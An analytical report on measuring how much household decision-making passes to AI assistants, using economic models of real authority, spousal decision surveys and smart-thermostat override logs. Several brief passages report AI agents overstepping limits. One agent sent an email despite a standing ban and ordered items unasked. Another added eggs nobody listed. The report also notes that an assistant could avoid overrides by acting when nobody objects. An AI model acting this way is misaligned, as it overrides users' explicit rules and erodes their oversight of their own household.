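# Measuring who makes the decisions in a household that uses an AI assistant

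## Carrying out a choice and setting it

A household assistant is an AI system that plans, buys, schedules or controls devices for one household. Earlier systems, such as the first smart speakers, mostly waited for a command. Newer ones remember conversations, infer a family's routines and increasingly act without being asked. *AI moves into family life* (Axios, 2026) describes this change. People keep the right to refuse what such a system proposes, but it is less clear how much of what happens in the home they still determine. No established instrument measures this for households.

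An assistant carries out a choice when it does what a person has already decided, such as ordering two litres of a particular milk that a parent asked for. It sets a choice when it determines what happens, whether or not a person approves it afterwards. If the same parent asks for "something for dinner on Thursday" and approves the assistant's suggestion of fish curry with little thought, the assistant has set the choice, even though the approval is genuine.

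### Household assistants in late 2026

Google is testing an assistant called CC with families in the United States. Up to six people share emails, receipts and calendar invitations with it, and it returns a daily briefing, a family calendar, shopping lists for school supplies and weekly meal plans (Oberoi, 2026, *This Google AI experiment wants to become your family's unpaid intern*). It fills in permission slips but does not submit forms or payments by itself. Meta's Muse, released in September 2026, is allowed to do more. Once a person gives it a goal, it draws up a plan and then, Meta says, "advances the work on its own" (quoted in Winnipeg Free Press, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). That work can include filling in forms and negotiating for the user.

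Other products have a narrower scope. Amazon's Alexa+ tracks regular grocery orders and the restaurants that family members have proposed and vetoed, according to Fortune (2025). More than 50,000 families were using Ollie, a meal-planning and grocery-shopping app, when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) wrote about it. *An Autonomous Agent Framework for Feature-Label Extraction from Device Dialogues* (Men, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents AirAgent, a system from the appliance maker Midea that manages a home's air by itself after spoken conversations with the residents.

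Accounts of families living with AI assistants come mostly from journalism. Amanda Caswell, who has three children, handed her family's administrative tasks to Muse and wrote in Tom's Guide's *I used Meta Muse as an AI house manager for my family* that the household had never been so organised. Jesse Genet, a former chief executive with seven children, has gone much further. According to Moneywise's *Mommy is talking to her robot*, one of her AI agents, Claire, tracks the family's groceries and reorders them when needed. Claire also noticed an upcoming holiday at Lake Tahoe and ordered a book for one of the children without being asked. Genet says she spends $2,000 to $3,000 a month on computing, so her household is not typical, but it shows what the technology can already do.

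### The stages of a decision

A household decision has at least five stages: noticing a need, finding options, choosing among them, acting, and checking the result. In the case of the Lake Tahoe book, the assistant did everything through the purchase, which left Genet only the checking. In a family that uses CC, the assistant may find the date of a school trip in an email and complete the registration form, but a person has to send the form.

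How much a user's approval can affect a decision depends on when the system asks for it. *A Generative AI-Driven Architecture for Whole-Home Intelligent Services* (Zhou, 2026) reviews designs for home AI systems and recommends a common sequence. A model interprets the request and plans candidate actions, another layer handles permissions and asks the user to confirm, fixed rules verify the action, and the system then executes it and records the result. By the time the system asks the user to confirm, it has already interpreted the request and narrowed the options. The sequence is based on engineering prototypes rather than observation of families, but commercial assistants that ask before they buy follow much the same order.

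A person can perform the decisive act without having made the choice. *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) describes how Matt Smith, an investor, gave his agent a photograph of a shopping list, checked out the cart it had filled, and received 72 eggs. Eggs were not on the list, and when Smith demanded a reason, the agent could not explain why it had added four cartons. A record of who pressed the button would attribute the purchase to Smith. This is a single anecdote from social media and doesn't indicate how often such things happen, but it shows that a person can approve an ordinary grocery order without having chosen everything in it.

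The first stage is the easiest to overlook because it leaves little trace. *AI is triaging mothers' hidden labor* (Axios, 2025) reports that AI companies now market assistants to overworked mothers as a way to hand over "anticipating, planning and reminding". If an assistant reminds a family about the dentist but never about a neglected friend, it has influenced how they spend the week before anyone compares options. A survey question such as "who decides about food?" combines all five stages in one answer.

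### Four ways an assistant comes to set choices

Almost every instruction leaves some details open. "Get groceries for the week" doesn't specify the brands, the quantities or the shop, so the assistant has to choose them. The room left open is the set of outcomes that an instruction still allows. Zhou describes home control as moving from explicit commands for single devices towards vague and abbreviated requests, which widens that room. An assistant can narrow it again by asking, as Google promises that CC will do when it lacks information, but it has to judge when to ask. *SMH-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents in simulated smart homes, counts a wrong choice between acting and asking for clarification as one type of error. Its results also suggest that the problem grows with the complexity of the home. In one of the two test settings, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 95.3% in simple homes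 and 83.8% in complex ones, which had more rooms, devices and constraints.

An assistant can also set a choice by selecting the options a person sees, since even a careful shopper cannot choose a good offer that never appeared. Shopping agents compare prices across websites, but they do not search everywhere. Amazon blocks Muse from its site, according to NPR's *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (2026), so somebody who carefully compares three offers from Muse is choosing from a list without Amazon's prices. NPR also reported tests by the payments company Visa in which AI models failed to recommend a product that met the customer's needs in 42% of runs. In more than half of those failures, or over a fifth of all runs, the model recommended an unsuitable product anyway.

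A standing rule is an instruction, given once, that lets the assistant act repeatedly without asking. Genet's grocery orders work this way, as do agents that watch a price for weeks or months. How much the person has settled depends on the wording. "Order the same oat milk every Friday" settles nearly everything, and each delivery carries out the original choice. "Keep the kitchen stocked" settles very little, so the assistant sets a new choice with every order, under an authorisation that may be months old. A rule that forbids something also settles little if the assistant disobeys it. Genet gave Claire access to her inbox on the condition that it never send emails for her. After Genet complained about a message she did not want to write, Claire sent one anyway.

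Finally, an assistant may change what people want. CC's memory stores facts such as a family's usual grocery items and favourite restaurants. If an assistant bases its suggestions on past purchases, and people buy what it suggests, its later suggestions will be based partly on its earlier ones, and a passing preference may become a habit. The evidence for this is thin. Desai (2026), in *My AI agent is making me lamer*, writes that she expected to spend the time her agents saved on things she loves, but instead finds herself asking an agent about discounts at ten in the evening. Her account can't show how she would have spent her evenings without the agents.

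### Formal and real authority

Economists have studied the difference between approving a decision and determining it. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. They consider a superior who can reverse anything a subordinate proposes. A superior who knows little about a matter will usually do best to accept the proposal, because their own choice might be worse. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority. Aghion and Tirole call this kind of approval rubber-stamping.

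Their model translates readily to a home, with a person as the superior and the assistant as the subordinate. The person looks into a matter with probability E, and in that case picks the option that he or she likes best. The assistant has a suggestion with probability e. If the person has not looked and the assistant has a suggestion, the person approves it. If neither knows anything, nothing happens. The probability that the assistant settles the matter, which is its real authority, is therefore

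(1 − E)e

Suppose e is 0.9. If the person looks into 60% of matters, the assistant's real authority is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. If the person looks into only 10%, it rises to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, even though the assistant and the rights of approval haven't changed.

The model also explains why people might look less. Let B be the value to the person of the best option, and let α be the fraction of that value that the assistant's preferred option delivers on average. Looking costs effort, g(E). The person's expected payoff is then

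EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

and it pays to look more only until the extra benefit, (1 − αe)B, equals the extra effort. With e at 0.9 and a poor match between the assistant's preferred options and the person's (α = 0.5), that benefit is 0.55B. With a close match (α = 0.95) it shrinks to 0.145B. A better assistant thus gives people a sound reason to stop checking.

A rise in the assistant's real authority therefore need not do much harm. If E falls from 0.6 to 0.1, the person loses 0.095B in expected value when α is 0.9, and 0.275B when α is 0.5, before counting the effort saved. The assistant's real authority rises to 0.81 for both values of α, so a measure of who sets choices cannot show by itself whether the household is worse off. Not every unchecked approval is rubber-stamping, either. Aghion and Tirole distinguish rubber-stamping from a superior's voluntary choice to leave minor matters to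 others and step in on important ones. The household equivalent is chosen delegation, in which people knowingly hand over a kind of decision and can take it back.

Several of the conditions that Aghion and Tirole associate with rubber-stamping are common in families. One is overload, because a superior who oversees too many matters has little time to learn about each. Another is urgency, such as when dinner has to be ready in half an hour. A third is having more than one superior. When several people share the benefit of checking, each has less reason to do it. For example, two parents may each assume that the other has read the meal plan. In the model, however, sharing the benefit lowers the total amount of checking only under some assumptions about the cost of effort. E can also differ between members of one family, so the assistant may have little real authority over the parent who set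 it up and a great deal over everyone else.

The analogy has limits. In a firm, subordinates put in more effort when they expect to get their way, and much of the paper is about how to encourage this. Software has no comparable motive. Its e depends on design and updates, and any private gain from a suggestion may go to the company that supplies the assistant. More importantly, the model assumes that a person who looks into a decision learns about all the options. At home, people may study only the options the assistant shows them, or judge those options by tastes it has helped to form. The expression (1 − E)e omits both influences, so it may understate the assistant's part in the decision.

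### The puzzle of falling overrides

A person overrides an assistant by changing or reversing what it suggested or did. For example, a household's assistant might make 100 suggestions a month about meals, purchases, appointments and heating, each of which needs a person's approval. The household might override 20 of the 100 suggestions in the first month and 4 in the sixth.

The assistant may have learned the household's tastes, people may have stopped looking at its suggestions, or their tastes may have moved towards the suggestions. Aghion and Tirole's model shows why the count of overrides alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. A person overrides a suggestion only after looking at it and finding that it does not fit. Let E be the probability that a person looks at a suggestion, and let α now be the probability that the suggestion fits. If people look at good and bad suggestions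 equally often, the expected share of overrides is E(1 − α). Different combinations of E and α can give the same share. The invented figures below are all consistent with the household's record.

| Per 100 suggestions | People look at | Fit current tastes | Overridden | Unwanted but approved unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 80 | 75 | 20 | 5 |
| Month 6, assistant has learned | 80 | 95 | 4 | 1 |
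| Month 6, people have stopped looking | 16 | 75 | 4 | 21 |
| Month 6, tastes have moved | 80 | 95 | 4 | 1 |

If the assistant has learned, the household gets what it wants more often than before and checks as much as it ever did. If people have stopped looking, 84 suggestions a month go through unseen, including 21 that nobody in the house would have picked. The last row has the same figures as the second, but they came about differently. The suggestions have not changed since month 1, and 25 in every 100 would still have been unwelcome to the household as it was then. Real households could also show some mixture of all three.

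Aghion and Tirole list the number of overrulings among the possible measures of real authority, but warn that subordinates hold back proposals they expect to fail. Similarly, an assistant that has learned to leave out fish will be overridden less often because the family's wishes now shape its suggestions, which is close to the opposite of the family losing control. Override counts from smart thermostat logs are ambiguous in the same way. Evidence on whether people looked at the suggestions would help to identify a household that has stopped checking, but it would not distinguish an assistant that has learned the family's tastes from a family whose tastes have moved. Asking the family whether the assistant suits them would not distinguish these two cases either, since people whose tastes had moved could honestly answer yes.

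## Asking household members who decides

Whether an assistant suits a family is a separate question from who makes the family's decisions. Since the 1950s, sociologists have asked married couples who makes their decisions, and these surveys are the closest existing measure. They covered husbands and wives, so the results don't measure how much an assistant decides, but they show which questions people answer consistently and how easily the answers mislead.

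### The classic survey and its critics

The best-known questionnaire comes from Robert Blood and Donald Wolfe's study of Detroit families, published in 1960. They asked wives who usually made the final decision on eight matters: the husband's job, the car, life insurance, holidays, the home, whether the wife should work, the choice of doctor and the weekly food budget (Hacker, 1977, *Problems in Defining and Measuring Marital Power Cross-Culturally*). They then sorted the couples by who made the most decisions. According to Madden (1982, *Perceived control and power in marriage*), 46% had an equal balance, 22% were husband-dominant and 22% were wife-dominant. Blood and Wolfe did not account for the remaining 10%.

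Their score gave every decision the same weight. Chien and Yi (2014), in *Marital Power Structure in Two Chinese Societies*, criticise this practice and offer an alternative. They asked scholars of the family to rank five kinds of decision by how much power each reflects, and calculated

100 × Σ wᵢxᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of decisions of kind i and xᵢ is one spouse's share in them, from 0 to 1. Scholars in Taiwan gave the management of daily expenses a weight of only 0.047, against 0.29 for family norms such as whether to live with elderly parents. Suppose that an assistant controlled all of a family's daily expenses and nothing else. With five equal weights it would score 20 out of 100, and with the Taiwanese weights 4.7. The scholars were judging power between spouses, however, and an assistant that makes hundreds of small purchases a year may matter more than the lower figure suggests.

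The sociologist Constantina Safilios-Rothschild called such research "wives' family sociology", because it left out the husbands' view. Hacker adds that people misremember and tend to give socially approved answers. Her main objection is that making a decision is not the same as having power. Couples may gladly leave a matter to one partner, and the real struggle may be over who assigns the decisions. She concludes that Blood and Wolfe measured authority more than power. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, they came closer to measuring formal authority than real authority.

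### Orchestration and implementation

According to Madden, Safilios-Rothschild later distinguished two kinds of power. Orchestration power is control over the infrequent but important decisions that determine how a family lives. Implementation power is control over the decisions that remain within the limits those decisions set. Parents who set a food budget and rule out meat have orchestration power over dinner, and an assistant that then picks the recipes has implementation power.

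Counting decisions can misidentify who has more power. Peplau and Campbell (1989), in *The Balance of Power in Dating and Marriage*, imagine a woman who decides what a couple does on dates, which friends they see and even what clothes her boyfriend wears. He leaves these decisions to her because he finds them trivial, and he rarely uses his veto because she follows his preferences so closely. He may well have more power than she does. An assistant that has learned a family's tastes could be in her position, and a survey about who decides would not record whose tastes the assistant was following.

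Questions about major decisions alone would also miss small decisions that can add up to a large one. An assistant that picks a family's meals for a year will have decided most of what the family eats, even if nobody asked it to choose their diet.

Some researchers have asked separately who decides and who acts. Hawkes and Taylor did this with 76 women in Mexican and Mexican-American farmworker families in California. According to Peplau and Campbell's summary, both spouses decided and both acted in 62% of the families. In some of the others, the husband decided and the wife acted, but the reverse never happened. In Madden's survey of 37 couples, wives who did more of the household tasks felt they had less control over whether they did them. An assistant could likewise do most of a household's chores while making few of its decisions.

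### When two people answer the same question

The Demographic and Health Surveys, a programme of household surveys in more than 90 countries, ask husbands and wives separately who usually decides on major household purchases. People can name themselves, their spouse, both jointly or someone else. *Taking Power* (Annan, Donald and colleagues, 2019) compared the answers of 71,274 couples in sub-Saharan Africa. On average across the countries, 47.5% of couples disagreed about who decides.

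Most of the disagreement was about whether a decision was joint. In 15.8% of couples, the husband said he decided and the wife said they decided together. In another 13.6%, the husband said they decided together and the wife said he decided. Only 7.9% contradicted each other completely, with each spouse claiming the decision or each assigning it to the other. The disagreement was also partly systematic. Compared with wives who claimed a smaller role than their husbands gave them, wives who claimed a larger one were more likely to own land and to earn more than their husbands.

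In *Lost in Interpretation*, Liaqat, Donald and colleagues (2021) investigated why spouses disagree about who makes decisions. They interviewed the husband and wife in 421 farming couples in the Philippines separately but at the same time, and found disagreement in 50.2% of cases. Asking about specific decisions instead of "major" ones made no difference, and couples agreed less often about activities in which both took part. But agreement was about 20 percentage points higher on how a decision had come about, such as whether there had been a conversation and who had joined it. Liaqat and colleagues conclude that the spouses largely remembered the same events but had different ideas of what makes somebody a decision-maker.

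Agreement also rose when the interviewers asked who would have the final say in a dispute. On major decisions about the couple's land, it rose from 56% to 78%, no doubt partly because respondents could not answer "jointly". This question would be nearly useless for measuring a household assistant's influence. People can usually refuse what an assistant suggests, so almost everyone would name a person, and the answers would only show who has formal authority. Questions about process are more promising because they concern events that people can recall and that researchers may be able to check against the assistant's records.

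Interviewing both members of a couple separately shows where they disagree about who decides. An AI assistant is a poor source for a second account. Matt Smith's agent, for example, could not explain why it had bought 72 eggs. Researchers can instead interview other members of the household, since a partner or teenager may see the assistant's role quite differently from the parent who set it up.

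### The work before the decision

*The Cognitive Dimension of Household Labor* (Daminger, 2019) draws on 70 interviews with members of 35 couples. It divides the mental work of running a home into anticipating needs, identifying options, deciding and monitoring the results. These match the stages of a decision described earlier, except that they leave out carrying out the decision.

Mothers carried more of the mental load than fathers, especially the anticipating and monitoring, but men and women took part in deciding about equally, according to RNZ's *The four stages of the mental load explained*. A survey that asked only who decides would have found near-equality in these families and missed most of the difference between the partners. It would also miss the work of an assistant that finds three options and leaves a person to pick one.

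The assistant may also replace one member of the family more than another. Suppose a mother used to find the options and a father used to choose among them. If the assistant takes over her part, the father can still truthfully say that he decides, so his answer would not show the change. A survey would need to record who did each part before the household began using the assistant.

Thirty-five couples are too few to show how common any pattern is, but larger surveys can cover the same topic. *A typology of US parents’ mental loads* uses answers from 3,000 American parents to 21 items about this kind of work.

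### Paying to keep control

Other researchers have tried to observe power directly. In a study described by Peplau and Campbell, Dolores Mack had 80 couples resolve differences in their questionnaire answers and then bargain in a role play, with the husband as shopkeeper and the wife as customer. Working-class husbands appeared slightly more powerful than middle-class husbands in the first task. In the bargaining, middle-class husbands appeared more powerful, because their wives paid an average of $102, compared with $91 for working-class wives. But middle-class couples may have been more comfortable spending money, so observed behaviour needs as much interpretation as people's answers.

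In *Measuring and Changing Control*, Ingvild Almås and colleagues (2018) offered women in poor households in North Macedonia choices between real payments to themselves and to their husbands. A woman who takes a smaller sum for herself over a larger one for her husband gives up household income to control it. Her willingness to pay for control is the most she will give up. On average the women were willing to pay, but they would give up less where a welfare programme had been paying mothers instead of heads of household. Almås and colleagues treat a high willingness to pay as a sign of a weak position, because a woman who already controls the family's money gains little by receiving it herself.

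A version for assistants could offer people either a $50 grocery voucher that the assistant spends or a smaller one that they spend themselves. Somebody who accepts a $45 voucher gives up $5 to choose the groceries. If somebody refuses to give up anything, the reason would be unclear, because they might trust the assistant, dislike shopping or expect to change the order anyway. The test would be better at showing whether people chose to delegate. If a person would pay a good deal to choose the groceries, yet the assistant has been choosing them for months, the person probably did not hand over that decision on purpose.

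### Defending choices that one did not make

Surveys rely on people knowing what they chose. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested this in a 2005 experiment with 120 participants, who looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and picked the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In 3 of the 15 rounds, however, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed immediately in about 13% of these rounds, and in no more than 26% even counting suspicions they voiced later. Many explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. The researchers called this failure to notice the swap "choice blindness".

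Hall, Johansson and colleagues repeated the test in a supermarket in 2010. Shoppers chose between two samples of jam or tea, and the researchers then secretly swapped the samples. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

The experiments involved quick choices with little at stake, and no AI system took part. A household has days to notice a wrong delivery, and 72 eggs are hard to overlook, but a different brand of pasta is easier to miss. If a parent is asked a week later why the family bought that brand, a sensible answer would be weak evidence that the parent chose it. The people in the experiments had also made a choice of their own, whereas someone using an assistant may have no earlier choice to remember.

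People might also claim control because they think they ought to have it, or misjudge how much they contributed to a plan made with an assistant. The evidence on the first point is mixed. In Peplau and Campbell's study of 231 student couples in Boston, 95% of the women and 87% of the men thought that partners should have exactly equal say, but only 49% of the women and 42% of the men said that their own relationship was equal. Many were therefore willing to admit that they fell short of their ideal, though people might be less willing to admit that an AI assistant chooses what they eat.

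### Five draft questions

The draft questions below apply these lessons to a household assistant and still need testing with families. Each adult answers alone, about one recent event such as last Thursday's dinner or the latest grocery order. Researchers can compare answers about a specific event with the assistant's records, though Liaqat and colleagues' results give no reason to expect more agreement about such an event. For every "who" question, people may tick more than one answer: me, another person, the assistant on its own initiative, the assistant following a standing rule, nobody, or don't know.

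| Stage | Question | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Who first pointed out that this was needed? | Purchases and plans that began with the assistant | Needs that nobody raised |
| Finding options | Who found the options you considered? | Reliance on the assistant's shortlist | Good options that the assistant left out |
| Choosing | Who first named the option you ended up with? | Choices that began as the assistant's suggestion | Whether the person would have picked the same thing anyway |
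| Acting | Who gave the go-ahead, and what did they look at first? | Approvals that people admit giving unseen | Careless looking, or checks that people only think they made |
| Checking | Who compared the result with what the household wanted? | Results that nobody checked | Mistakes that the checker missed |

The parent who approved fish curry for Thursday's dinner with little thought would probably answer "me" if asked who usually decides about dinner. The draft questions would also record that the parent raised the need, the assistant found the options and named the curry, and the parent approved it after a glance. Adding the five answers into one score would hide this pattern and bring back the problem of equal weights. If somebody ticks the standing rule, a follow-up question should cover who gave it, when, and in what words.

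Short stories could show whether people understand a survey's answer options in the same way. *Unpacking joint decision making*, a survey tool from the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), describes Peter, who makes major purchases from the couple's savings without consulting his wife, Maria, but asks her about details such as the brand and the maximum price. Respondents place the household on a five-step ladder between "the wife decides" and "the husband decides". In a version for assistants, a family might decide to buy a kettle and leave the brand and price to the assistant. If two parents place that family on very different steps, their answers about their own home may also differ because they understand the options differently.

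Asking the question about the go-ahead every month could also show that a household has stopped looking at the assistant's suggestions, if people answer honestly.

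## What overrides and disputes in smart homes show

Smart-home devices log what people do, so researchers depend less on what people remember or admit. Thermostats offer the most evidence. They were making small decisions for families long before household assistants could hold a conversation, and a person who dislikes the temperature can usually change it in seconds. Field studies give several reasons, besides being happy with the temperature, why people leave a setting alone.

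### How to compute an override rate

A typical log records the time of each change, the old and new settings, and whether the change came from the schedule, the wall unit or an app. An override rate is the number of times people changed what the system had set, divided by the number of times they could have done so. The opportunities are harder to count than the overrides. If a thermostat changes the temperature six times a day for 30 days, and a family overrides it nine times over six of those days, the family has overridden 5% of the 180 changes but made an override on 20% of the days. If somebody was at home and awake for only 90 of the changes, counting only those as opportunities gives a rate of 10%.

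The override rate also depends on what counts as an override. A family tired of turning up the heating every evening may change the schedule instead. That one edit replaces about 30 overrides a month, and the rate falls because the schedule now matches what the family wants.

When overrides are rare, a month without any may be due to chance. If a person overrides an assistant once a month on average, and each override is independent of the others, the probability of a month without any is e⁻¹, or 37%, and the probability of three such months in a row is 5%. If the person averages six overrides a month, the probability of a month without any is e⁻⁶, or about one in 400.

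Even an override rate that stays low for months is hard to interpret. Suppose an assistant lowers the heating to 18°C at ten every night and nobody ever changes it. The family may like a cool house. One parent may hate it but have given up because the other always turns the heating back down. A grandmother may not know how to use the app, and a teenager who does may not have an account. Perhaps nobody notices the temperature any more, though only testing whether people still pay attention to it could confirm that. Somebody may also put on a jumper instead of changing the setting, and the thermostat wouldn't record that.

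### Learning thermostats in the 2010s

The Nest, released in October 2011, was the first mass-market thermostat in the United States to use machine learning. It built a schedule from about a week of people's temperature changes and kept adjusting it as they made more changes. In *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman (2013) interviewed 23 people from 19 households that had installed a Nest. Ten of the households also kept a diary for three weeks. Nine participants thought that the Nest remembered their settings well enough, and eight thought that its learning worked badly.

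One man was satisfied with his Nest thermostat in February 2012 but was thinking of removing it by August. His pregnant daughter had come to stay and disliked the heat, so the family turned the temperature down for her, and the Nest treated this as a new habit. "I feel like I've lost control over it," he said. The override worked at the time, but the Nest also used it to choose later settings that he did not want.

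People who understand that a thermostat learns from their adjustments may make fewer of them. Another participant adjusted his Nest constantly in the first week, found that it had learned a chaotic schedule, and erased everything. From then on he made no more than three changes a day. He was managing what the thermostat learned, but someone who looked only at the number of changes would think he had lost interest in it.

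Once they had settled on a schedule, most participants paid less attention to it and to the record of their energy use. One woman discovered that the feature that turned down the cooling when the house was empty had not worked for several days during the hottest week of the summer. Yang and Newman point out that people usually notice a change made by such a system only afterwards, if at all.

Easier controls can raise the override rate. Another woman had found her old thermostat so confusing that she wore a sweatshirt indoors in summer rather than touch it. With the Nest, she and her husband checked the temperature on their phones and changed it when they liked. Her overrides would have gone up even if the new thermostat's settings were better than the old one's.

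### Manual and learning designs compared

Alan, Shann and colleagues (2016), in *It is too Hot*, compared a manual thermostat with two learning ones in 30 British homes over four weeks in early 2015. Ten households used each design. The price of heating changed every half hour, between 5 and 35 pence, and each household could keep whatever it didn't spend on heating from a £100 budget.

With the manual design, people specified how warm they wanted the house at each price. The "direct learning" design treated each press of the plus or minus button as evidence of a person's tastes, so it could take several presses to move the temperature by half a degree. The "indirect learning" design kept a person's chosen temperature for an hour and then returned to the one it had learned. All three designs had a boost button, which turned the heating on for an hour without affecting what the thermostat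 learned. The final row of the table adds up the averages Alan and colleagues reported.

| Average per household over four weeks | Manual | Direct learning | Indirect learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature changes on the main screen | 36.7 | 13.3 | 18.5 |
| Temperature changes on the settings page | – | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| Changes to the heating schedule | 18.2 | 47.8 | 21.8 |
| One-hour boosts | 17.5 | 7.3 | 14.2 |
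| Total | 72.4 | 74.8 | 57.0 |

Households with direct learning made nearly the same total number of changes as households with the manual design. They made about a third as many temperature changes on the main screen but changed their schedules much more, so counting only main-screen changes would understate how often they intervened compared with the manual group. Alan and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the designs, which is unsurprising with ten households in each group. Households also varied widely: the standard deviation for main-screen changes in the manual group was 52.8, well above the average.

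The researchers interviewed 26 of the households afterwards. All participants said they were happy for the thermostat to respond to prices on their behalf, though one man added that overriding it had to be "very straightforward". A woman with the direct learning design wanted to make more of the decisions herself. Some participants thought the thermostat was learning what they liked at different times of day, when it was learning only what they liked at different prices. They could override it whenever they wanted, but they misunderstood what it was learning from them.

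One retired man hardly touched his heating schedule because the same hours had suited him for 25 years. The thermostat was running on hours he had chosen long ago, so his low count of changes means something different from that of a person who has given up on adjusting the thermostat.

Alan and colleagues also describe an earlier six-week trial, in which 12 people used a software agent that chose their electricity tariffs. When people could adjust how much the agent did by itself, they took responsibility for bad results. This could mislead anyone who uses interviews to explain a log. People may accept responsibility for a decision because they could have prevented it, even if the agent made it.

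### Whether overrides change the outcome

An override count measures how often people intervene but not how much effect they have. Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022) studied that effect through energy use in *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*. According to their 2021 draft, *Smart Tech, Dumb Humans*, they ran two field experiments in which randomly chosen households received a free smart thermostat, including installation. They then examined 18 months of energy records.

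Brandon and colleagues found no evidence that smart thermostats reduced energy use. Engineers had predicted savings on the assumption that people would leave the thermostats' efficient settings alone. The researchers examined almost four million records of system events, including people's interactions with the thermostats, and concluded that users' behaviour explained the gap between the prediction and the result.

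This result is disappointing for an energy company but rather reassuring about who determines the temperature, because it suggests that residents kept a good deal of real authority over their heating. The experiments are also a better guide than a count of overrides, since they compare households that received the device with similar households that did not. However, they measured energy use for whole households, which can't show which members got the temperature they wanted.

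### Newer and larger logs

The available logs have since grown much larger. Customers of the thermostat maker ecobee have donated readings taken every five minutes from January 2017 to December 2025. Some studies of ecobee thermostats concern demand response, in which a utility company adjusts its customers' thermostats for a few hours to relieve the electricity grid. Each event gives a household a clear opportunity to override the adjustment, which makes the override rate easier to define.

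*Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data* covers about 5,000 American households enrolled in demand flexibility programmes. Indoor and outdoor temperatures, housing type, earlier overrides and earlier exposure to demand flexibility events all helped to explain who overrode the thermostat adjustments. A household's override rate can therefore change with the weather, even if its members' opinion of the automation stays the same. School holidays and birthdays can similarly distort a comparison between an assistant's override rates in January and June.

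Overrides may also be too rare and irregular to reveal much about one home. ASHRAE, an engineering society for heating and cooling, interviewed a researcher who had hoped to find thermostats that people overrode repeatedly under similar conditions. Most of the thermostats had few overrides, and the conditions varied surprisingly widely, according to ASHRAE's *How Users Overriding Smart Thermostats Affects Energy Performance*. The researcher wanted to repeat the analysis with another manufacturer's thermostats, which might have different controls and default override settings. Until someone does, comparing override rates between brands would be unwise.

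Utility companies want fewer overrides, because each one weakens a demand-response programme. *Impact analysis of personalized thermostat demand response* used more than 151,000 interactions with ecobee thermostats to predict how often people would override adjustments tailored to them. Such tailoring may reduce overrides by making people more comfortable, but a company that designs an assistant to minimise overrides could also succeed by making changes when nobody is likely to object. The override rate would then be poor evidence of whether the household is still in charge.

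A log can miss overrides. Zaidi, Karanika and colleagues (2026), in *Control in Context*, surveyed 43 owners of smart-home devices and interviewed eight of them. Participants moved freely between physical switches, manufacturers' apps and central hubs such as Google Home, depending on convenience, the task and what they expected to work. A researcher with data from only one app would not see changes made by other means. When somebody turns a dial on the wall, the thermostat ordinarily cannot identify who did it.

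### Unequal control within a household

Yang and Newman interviewed only the person in charge of the thermostat in most of the households they studied. That person was a man in 18 of the 19 homes. One father set his schedule by hand because he thought the rest of the family chose wasteful temperatures and did not want the Nest to learn from them. His family could still turn the dial, but they had no influence on the schedule.

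Koshy, Park and colleagues (2021), in *We Just Use What They Give Us*, call the people who introduce new functions to a smart home "pilot users" and those who do not "passenger users". Through an online survey and one-hour interviews, they found that this division was common in homes with more than one user. The homes reflected the values of their pilot users, which made it harder for passenger users to fit the devices into their daily lives.

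Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Just Automate It*, describe how such differences arise. They visited 21 Taiwanese families and interviewed 46 parents and children, first individually and then together. Fathers more often configured the technology, while mothers more often adjusted it when it did not fit the day's circumstances. One father had scheduled his daughter's air conditioner to switch off at night, but she did not fall asleep at the same time every day, so her mother waited until she was asleep and then turned on the timer by hand. When the mother forgot, the father messaged her the next morning.

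The same couple disagreed about hot water. He limited the water heater to 42°C because he thought it wasteful to heat water further and then mix it with cold. She preferred 50°C in winter. She would turn it up and he would turn it back down, which she sometimes discovered only after undressing for a shower. She said she eventually "gave in" and got used to adjusting the temperature herself before showering.

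The husband had set the temperature to which this water heater kept returning, and his wife had to override it whenever she wanted a different one. A log would therefore show many overrides by her, which could be mistaken for a sign of control. A water heater does not learn or plan, so this dispute was between two people rather than with an AI system, but a standing rule given to a household assistant could produce the same pattern. If one parent tells it to keep the weekly shop under a certain amount, the other may have to ask for an exception every week. Researchers would have to look at whose setting remains when nobody intervenes, as well as who intervenes most.

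Some members of the Taiwanese families had little chance to override anything. One mother could change the air conditioner's schedule only through her husband's phone. A father sometimes disabled a wall control so that his wife could not use the voice assistant to turn on the lights in the morning, and she assumed the assistant was broken. A log with no overrides by either woman would not mean that she was content.

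Other people avoided a setting without changing it. One mother kept the air conditioning at 27°C to save energy, and her children went to their father's room, where it was about 22°C. Her air conditioner's log would record no disagreement.

Even a log that identifies the speaker can attribute a choice to the wrong person. In one family, Google Home responded best to the eight-year-old son and worst to his mother. When it didn't respond to her, she asked him to repeat the command. The device would have recorded his voice, although the choice was hers.

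Hong and colleagues suggest that smart homes could show who changed a setting and why, and periodically prompt families to reconfirm their defaults. This would help researchers as well as residents. The families in the study lived mostly in northern Taiwan, had relatively high incomes, and were studied at only one point in time, so the study can't show how common these arrangements are or whether they last.

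### A level rate that hides a change

Suppose an assistant makes 100 decisions a month about heating, meals and shopping for a family of three, and family members can change any of them. Anna set up the assistant, Ben is her husband, and Clara is their 16-year-old daughter. The figures are invented.

| Overrides per 100 decisions | Month 1 | Month 3 | Month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 8 | 11 | 14 |
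| Ben | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Clara | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Household | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The household overrides 20% of decisions throughout, so the bottom row alone doesn't show that Clara has stopped overriding the assistant. She went from six overrides a month to none, which would rarely happen by chance alone.

The assistant may have learned what Clara likes. Or she may now ask her mother to make changes for her, in which case some of Anna's 14 overrides express Clara's wishes. Anna may also have removed Clara from the account, which researchers could check in the account's permission records.

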